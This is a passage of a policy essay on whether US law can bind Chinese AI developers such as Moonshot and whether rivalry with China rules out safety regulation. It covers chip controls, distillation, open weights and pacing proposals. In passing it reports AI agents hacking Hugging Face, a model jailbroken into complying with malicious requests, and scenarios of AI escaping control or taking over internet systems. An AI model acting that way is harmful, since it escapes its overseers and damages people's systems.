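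"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them would need about 160 days to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations. They would need more than ten years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

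Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the limit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one training run among several buildings. Serving customers is easier to divide, because each question can go to a different machine. Moonshot might still serve customers by renting small amounts of compute from several unconnected companies.

Operators that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned projects. Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

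That is good evidence that the rule can deprive Moonshot of compute. It doesn't yet show how well BIS can enforce the rule, because the duty to get a licence depends on what the exporter knows, and a Chinese customer could use a foreign intermediary to hide its identity.

#### American hosts and customers

American companies use Chinese models and may also start distributing them. In June, Microsoft was among the companies considering offering them on its platform, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. They attributed this to price, near-frontier performance and the freedom to adapt the models.

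Congress can regulate all of these American companies. It could forbid them to host Kimi K3, or allow it only after an American laboratory has tested the model. It could also bar Moonshot from selling directly to Americans. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

Moonshot has potential licensing revenue to lose. The House committees noted that newer licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would let a developer earn money from a model it had published.

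#### Terms of service and distillation

Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers, and it can also use the reasoning behind those answers if that reasoning is visible. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers' terms of use restrict customers from using distillation to build a competitor.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of breaking those terms on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They bought access through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", shared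 premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

The advisory also accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers in that time for the last stage of training, but it can't have built most of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them.

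Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It dates one set of DeepSeek's activities to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. The error is a reason for caution about how much of China's progress the agencies attribute to copying, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-run Global Times that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the reply came shortly before planned talks between the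 two governments. The ministry has a point about the technique, which the US agencies called legitimate in research. Kratsios had objected to doing it covertly. Defending distillation in general doesn't rebut the accusation that Moonshot used false routes to get around a ban.

The agencies mostly left the remedy to American companies, advising them to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A company can also close an account or sue for breach of contract, but Moonshot can open another account through an intermediary, and an American judgment would be hard to collect in China.

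### Which holds could impose a safety duty

| Hold | Who must comply | What it could require for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Chip sellers, and buyers who accept the conditions | Testing or reporting by Moonshot, if Washington agreed to sell |
| Rented data centres | Exporters and data-centre operators | Reports on large training runs |
| American hosts and business users | Those companies | Tests and safeguards on American services |
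| Moonshot's sales to Americans | Moonshot | Tests or disclosure as a condition of sale |
| Terms of service | Whoever opens the account | Nothing about how Moonshot builds or tests its models |

Export licences can carry conditions. When BIS relaxed its policy on sales of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China, it asked sellers to describe how the buyer would check its customers and to list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS could in principle allow chip sales to Moonshot only if Moonshot let outsiders test a model before release.

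Washington can't withhold a chip to slow Moonshot down and also offer it in exchange for cooperation. At present it bars sales of the best US chips to Moonshot, so it can't make those sales conditional on safety. If it allowed them on that condition, Moonshot would catch up faster, and Beijing might forbid the deal. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, an Nvidia chip that Washington had approved for sale.

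A condition on data centres would be easier to enforce, because a Malaysian or European operator wants more American chips and has much less reason to protect Moonshot's secrets. But it would cover only the training Moonshot did in those data centres. When Moonshot works in Beijing on Chinese-owned machines, the United States can restrict supplies but has no practical way to make the company write a safety plan, accept an auditor or stop a training run.

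Restrictions also do not necessarily stop a company from advancing. Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to send it any item covered by the export rules. The House committees reported that by September 2026 CAISI's parent agency had judged Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking.

### Why publishing a model weakens rules on its seller

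Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the model is about 1.4 terabytes, small enough for a portable hard drive. Anyone who has a copy can make more, and a court order against Moonshot would not delete those copies. Running the model takes a server with several expensive chips, so control over hardware still excludes most individuals, but not a bank, a university or a well-funded criminal group.

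Whoever obtains the model can also change it. The House committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Another company might adapt the model, rename it and put it inside its own product, whose customers may never learn where the model came from. The committees compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace. Officials can find a Huawei radio on a mast more easily than a renamed model inside another company's product.

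South Korea provides an early example of the danger. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool developed in China and running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was using a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have switched it off.

A government could instead regulate inference, the computing that a model does each time somebody uses it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. For example, a government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and keep records, much as banks do. Ansari finds that major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of the 20 methods commercially.

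That readiness depends on the company running the model being willing to cooperate. Ansari judges none of the 20 methods adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, but controls on the surrounding platform, such as a filter that checks each request, can survive it. Those platform controls don't work when users host the model on their own machines. A domestic rule could therefore cover Kimi K3 on an American cloud service but miss a copy on a private server, even in California.

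These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five, which is reassuring but a small check. But the conclusion about private hosting doesn't depend much on the ratings, because a cloud company can't monitor a computer it doesn't run.

Open-weight release may become less common. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, and the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If developers stopped releasing weights, foreign users would depend on the developers' own servers for new models, and those users' governments would again have a seller to regulate, though the models already published would stay in circulation.

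### What a lead of several months is worth

The US lead in AI may mean that US law still covers the developers that matter most, because new dangers will appear first in their models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model too good at hacking for general release. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. Firefox's developers had five months to repair their software before anyone could download a similar tool.

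Anthropic chose to do this, but a law could require every American developer to do the same. It could also require developers to protect their unreleased models from theft, so that a rival couldn't skip the months of work needed to catch up. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, limits on access to American models would also slow them down.

The other reading is that a US safety rule offers protection only until Chinese models catch up with American ones. Fable 5 blocks requests for help with hacking, but Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. K3 is less capable at hacking, so Fable 5's safeguards still keep a better tool from attackers. That will no longer be true once a model as capable as Fable 5 is free to download.

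A rule can also shorten American developers' lead over Chinese developers. Suppose the lead is six months and a testing requirement delays every American release by two. If Chinese developers keep to their own timetable, the lead falls to four months. If they depend on copying American models, part of the delay affects them too, and the lead falls by less. The first case is closer to the truth for capabilities that Chinese developers can build without copying.

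How much a lead of a few months helps depends on what people can do in that time. Software companies can fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, so even a short lead can prevent a lot of damage. It helps much less against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because a few months is too short to build up vaccines and other defences. While only American companies can build a system that escapes its developer's control, US law could make them take precautions against that. Once Moonshot could build one in Beijing, only the Chinese government could require the same precautions there.

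## The argument that rivalry with China rules out regulation

A safety rule that delays American developers can shorten their lead over Chinese ones. Some American officials and companies go further and say that the United States would lose too much by regulating frontier AI while it is competing with China. They don't deny that US law could bind the developers.

At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

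1. Regulation slows American developers.
2. Chinese developers will not slow down in return.
3. The American lead is so small that the delay could cost it.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation prevents.

Someone can accept all four premises and still believe that advanced AI is very dangerous. The danger may even strengthen the argument, because it is a reason to want the more careful country to build the technology first. But the argument counts against a particular rule only if the premises are true of that rule, and rules differ greatly in how much they slow developers down.

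### Who makes the argument

In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he described a race with adversaries and said that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the administration's AI Action Plan treats winning the race as a national security and economic imperative.

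*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects similar statements. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

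OpenAI cited rivalry with China when it asked for protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also said the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not.

Words such as "cumbersome" and "excessive" allow for lighter rules, so these statements aren't arguments against all regulation. OpenAI has since endorsed Illinois's audit law and asked California to strengthen SB 53, so it evidently no longer thinks that competition with China rules out every state law.

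### How much rules slow American developers

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the willingness to give up safety rules in exchange for speed. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He argues that regulation often helps innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, while unclear liability can paralyse a company.

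Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary compliance costs would decide a race between two countries.

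It is weaker evidence that safety rules would make AI developers faster. An emissions standard encourages carmakers to invent cleaner engines. An AI safety rule might similarly encourage better safety methods, but those methods wouldn't necessarily make a model more capable. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both companies also received generous government subsidies.

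How much a rule delays a developer depends mostly on what it requires. SB 53 requires documents and reports, which cost a company like OpenAI a tiny fraction of its revenue and leave most of its engineers free to keep working. Testing before release can delay sales without delaying research. OpenAI waited 13 days between the limited and public releases of GPT-5.6 and could work on its next model during that time.

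Rivalry with China is a serious objection to limits on AI research, because those limits are meant to cause delay. California's proposed SB 27 would restrict the compute that a company spends on AI research, and Amodei wants a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build better ones. The objection has little force against SB 53, which is not meant to cause delay.

### What China requires of its own developers

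China already regulates AI services before their release, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's security and file details with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and needed months to pass.

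These filings mostly concern content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", then discrimination, business secrets and privacy. To pass, a company must put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The standard mentions that AI might deceive people or copy itself, but its pass marks are based on what a chatbot says.

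The 2023 rules also exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Moonshot can therefore train a model in Beijing and use it internally without filing anything under them. China's rules can delay a product, but they don't restrict research as SB 27 would.

Chinese developers have also published less about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In tests by CAISI, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so the comparison may not describe current Chinese models.

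The Chinese government does not dismiss the danger of AI. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's remark does not show that China would match an American slowdown, but Washington has never offered one, so the claim that China would refuse is a prediction.

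The prediction could also be self-fulfilling. If each government expects the other to race, each has a reason to drop its own precautions. Abiri's title refers to this outcome, in which both countries deregulate to stay ahead and both become less safe.

### What a short lead is worth

Abiri argues that countries would be giving up permanent safety rules for a temporary advantage. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The estimated American lead of four to eight months in mid-2026 also suggests that Chinese developers soon match American advances.

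This is a good reply to anyone who promises that deregulation will secure a lasting lead, but it is less effective against someone who only wants to avoid falling behind. The United States might have to keep up its pace just to stay a few months ahead, and that lead could matter if an important military capability appeared in that time.

Anthropic's 2028 paper argues that a near tie with China would make safety harder, because companies would release models with fewer checks and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls, stopping Chinese labs from copying American models and adopting AI faster at home. It also expects safety talks with China to go better with such a lead.

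Anthropic accepts that a small lead is a problem but treats it as a reason to enlarge the lead, not to avoid regulation. This approach is risky because a government can always postpone regulation by saying the lead is still too small. Anthropic itself has supported regulation without waiting for a larger lead. It endorsed SB 53, and in June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests of models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

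The events of 2026 only partly support Anthropic's prediction about governments. Illinois passed its audit law and members of both parties drafted federal rules while Chinese developers were only months behind US ones. Congress passed none of those federal rules, but disagreement over state laws was at least as much of a reason as rivalry with China.

### Weighing the lead against the harm

Anthropic says of its Mythos Preview model that, if a Chinese lab had built something similar first, the Chinese government would have had the first opportunity to use it against American infrastructure. The company also fears that AI will let authoritarian governments carry out surveillance and repression with fewer people.

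In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is not obvious that the US government would still control it.

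Leading China in AI doesn't protect Americans from their own developers' mistakes. A model that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco can attack American hospitals just as easily as one from Beijing. Abiri similarly argues that weak safeguards on an American model could help a terrorist group anywhere develop biological weapons.

Even if losing the lead would be worse than the accident a rule is meant to prevent, the rule might still be worth having. What matters is how much the rule changes the probability of each. Suppose it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *r* and raises the probability of losing the lead by *q*. If the catastrophe would do harm *H* and losing the lead would do harm *L*, the rule does more good than harm when

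*r* × *H* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose the catastrophe would do harm *H* and losing the lead would be ten times as bad. A rule that cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raised the risk of losing the lead by 0.1 points would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent 0.02*H* of expected harm and add only 0.01*H*. If it raised the risk of losing the lead by 1 point, it would add 0.1*H*, five times the expected harm it prevented.

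Nobody knows the real values, but *q* is probably close to zero for a reporting law like SB 53, so even a small safety benefit could justify the law. A long mandatory slowdown might have a much larger safety benefit, but *q* would be larger too.

### What the public would choose

In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. Given a choice between two approaches, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Nearly four in five Republicans chose to keep the rules.

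That question did not mention China, but the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked about the race directly in June 2024. It found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favoured that answer because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose caution and still feel they were being tough on China.

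These results suggest that politicians who vote for safety rules have little to fear from voters who want to win the AI race with China, though opinions might change if a Chinese company took an obvious lead. The results don't show which policy is safer.

### Rivalry as a reason for chip controls

Many of the people who say that rivalry with China rules out safety regulation also cite that rivalry to justify export controls on chips. Critics see a contradiction, since chip controls interfere heavily with American business while SB 53 mainly requires paperwork. The controls stop Nvidia from selling its best products in one of the world's largest markets.

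Supporting chip controls while opposing safety rules is consistent if keeping the lead is all that matters, because chip controls slow China and safety rules slow the United States. But anyone who takes this view has accepted that the government may impose large costs on American companies for the sake of security. They can't object to a safety rule merely because it also imposes costs on those companies. They have to show that the rule would harm security more than it helps.

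The Trump administration has also been willing to slow a leading American developer, as it did with the June export order against Anthropic.

Amodei supports both chip controls and domestic rules. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten chip controls, including the Chip Security Act, which is meant to make it possible to check where exported chips are. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Amodei's essay, agrees with him on this.

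Tighter chip controls may make it harder to reach the understanding with China that Amodei hopes for. Bauschard asks how Beijing would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Beijing might become more willing to negotiate, as Anthropic expects, or might see a proposal for shared limits as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed both strict chip controls and a slowdown in AI development. These positions are also consistent with each other, and both suit Nvidia's business, since it sells chips to nearly every developer.

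### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing" AI development, meaning slowing it enough for safety work to keep up, not stopping it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

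Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and the last step would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

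He also wrote that pacing need not sacrifice the US lead, but this would be difficult because a slowdown of one or two years is longer than the lead of four to eight months. The United States would need the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain from tighter controls, and a two-year slowdown would use up all of that. The alternative is for Chinese developers to slow down as well, through an agreement or because they have fewer American advances to copy.

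Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea within a day. Huang had dissented two days earlier. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had posted repeatedly that week about the importance of winning.

Other critics think the plan relies too much on the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but does not think the industry should police itself. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors can influence a bank through the government's power to impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay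 Anthropic's share offering.

Anthropic had by then proposed a federal law with some of the enforcement that Karpf wanted. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that would impose civil penalties for false statements and let the government block risky models. Developers would publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators is meant to keep developers from choosing the most lenient one.

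### The six-week delay and longer waits

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Under his proposal, a government agency could make the period much longer.

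Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Six weeks is a sixth to a third of the American lead, but a six-week delay in training probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model to estimate a median postponement of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This is mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than a run in November could have.

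Lifland's group also estimated the effect of the waiting periods on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the point at which AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | About 2% | About 1% |
| 14-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks | 12% | 6% |
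| 14-day wait | Most white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 23% | 12% |
| 60–90-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 months | 50% | 25% |
| 60–90-day wait | Most white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 88–125% | 44–63% |

The percentages are calculated as if the whole American frontier slows by the estimated amount and Chinese developers don't slow at all. On those assumptions, Anthropic's training delay barely shortens the American lead, while the proposed legal waiting period could use up a four-month lead. Supporters of pacing should take that second possibility seriously.

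The estimates are uncertain. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. The estimate for the longer waiting period rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The lead could also grow or shrink before AI reaches either milestone.

Lifland doesn't think the waiting period would be enough. He expects developers to need many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

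His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how hard the safety problem is. A longer lead might provide enough time if another year of research would solve it, but if it needs ten years, the United States can't gain that time without China's cooperation, even with much stricter chip controls.

### One company's delay and a rule for everyone

A delay by Anthropic alone does not necessarily shorten the American lead, because the lead depends on the best model from any American company. If OpenAI keeps its usual pace, Chinese developers will be just as far behind. For the same reason, the delay does little to slow the frontier. A commentary on Amodei's September essay quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

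Anthropic would lose customers and influence if it waited alone, and the prospect of such losses limits how long any company will wait by itself. A federal rule would remove that disadvantage by making all American developers wait, but it would also cause the full delay shown in the table and put the American lead at risk.

A rule for everyone would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they copy American models and research, but only after a delay. Suppose Chinese developers did nothing but copy American advances, each six months after it appeared, and all American developers stopped for two months. The Chinese developers would still have six months of American advances to copy, so the gap would first shrink to four months. Later they would run out of advances to copy and have to wait for new ones, and the gap would return to six months.

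Chinese developers also make their own advances, so the Americans would not recover all of the two months. If the delay eventually slowed Chinese developers by a third as much, the gap would settle at about four months and three weeks.

A waiting period on internal use of new models could delay an American developer more than its Chinese competitors. If Anthropic could sell a new model to the public but not use it for its own research, Moonshot might buy access through an intermediary and use it immediately. Congress could reduce the problem by delaying public release as well, though American customers would also have to wait.

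### The White House Accord

American companies have accepted some limits despite the race. The White House Accord calls for its signatories to adopt "four layers of controls and auditing", Basu reports. These include outside evaluators and independent oversight by the company's board. In Amodei's view, the Accord includes some of the steps he had proposed two weeks earlier. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

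*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's commitments as voluntary, so Karpf's objection to evaluators without penalties applies to the Accord too. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned its leaders about safety months before the company's models hacked anyone, and that the leaders had dismissed the warnings. A company that ignores its own staff could also ignore an outside evaluator, unless a regulator or court could intervene.

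Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivalry with China rules out regulation. If American companies can voluntarily accept audits and board oversight without losing the race, a law requiring the same things would probably not make them lose it either. A law could slow them more if it came with long approval procedures, but Congress could leave those out.

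### The incident channel with China

Three days before the Accord, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

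The channel could be useful even if neither country trusts the other. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake the attack for a US government operation, and an early warning could prevent retaliation. But the announcement doesn't require either country to test models, admit inspectors or slow down.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel for each government to alert the other quickly if one of its country's models caused a serious incident. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or how it would respond to a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had planned another round of talks for November, but neither appears to have announced a result by early December.

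The two countries have agreed on a limit before, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give AI those decisions and neither had to let the other check. A joint slowdown would be much harder, since each country would want proof that the other wasn't secretly training a better model. Governments could look for large data centres and monitor the supply of chips, but inspectors would probably also need access to some of the sites. Amodei lists verification among the main challenges of his third step.
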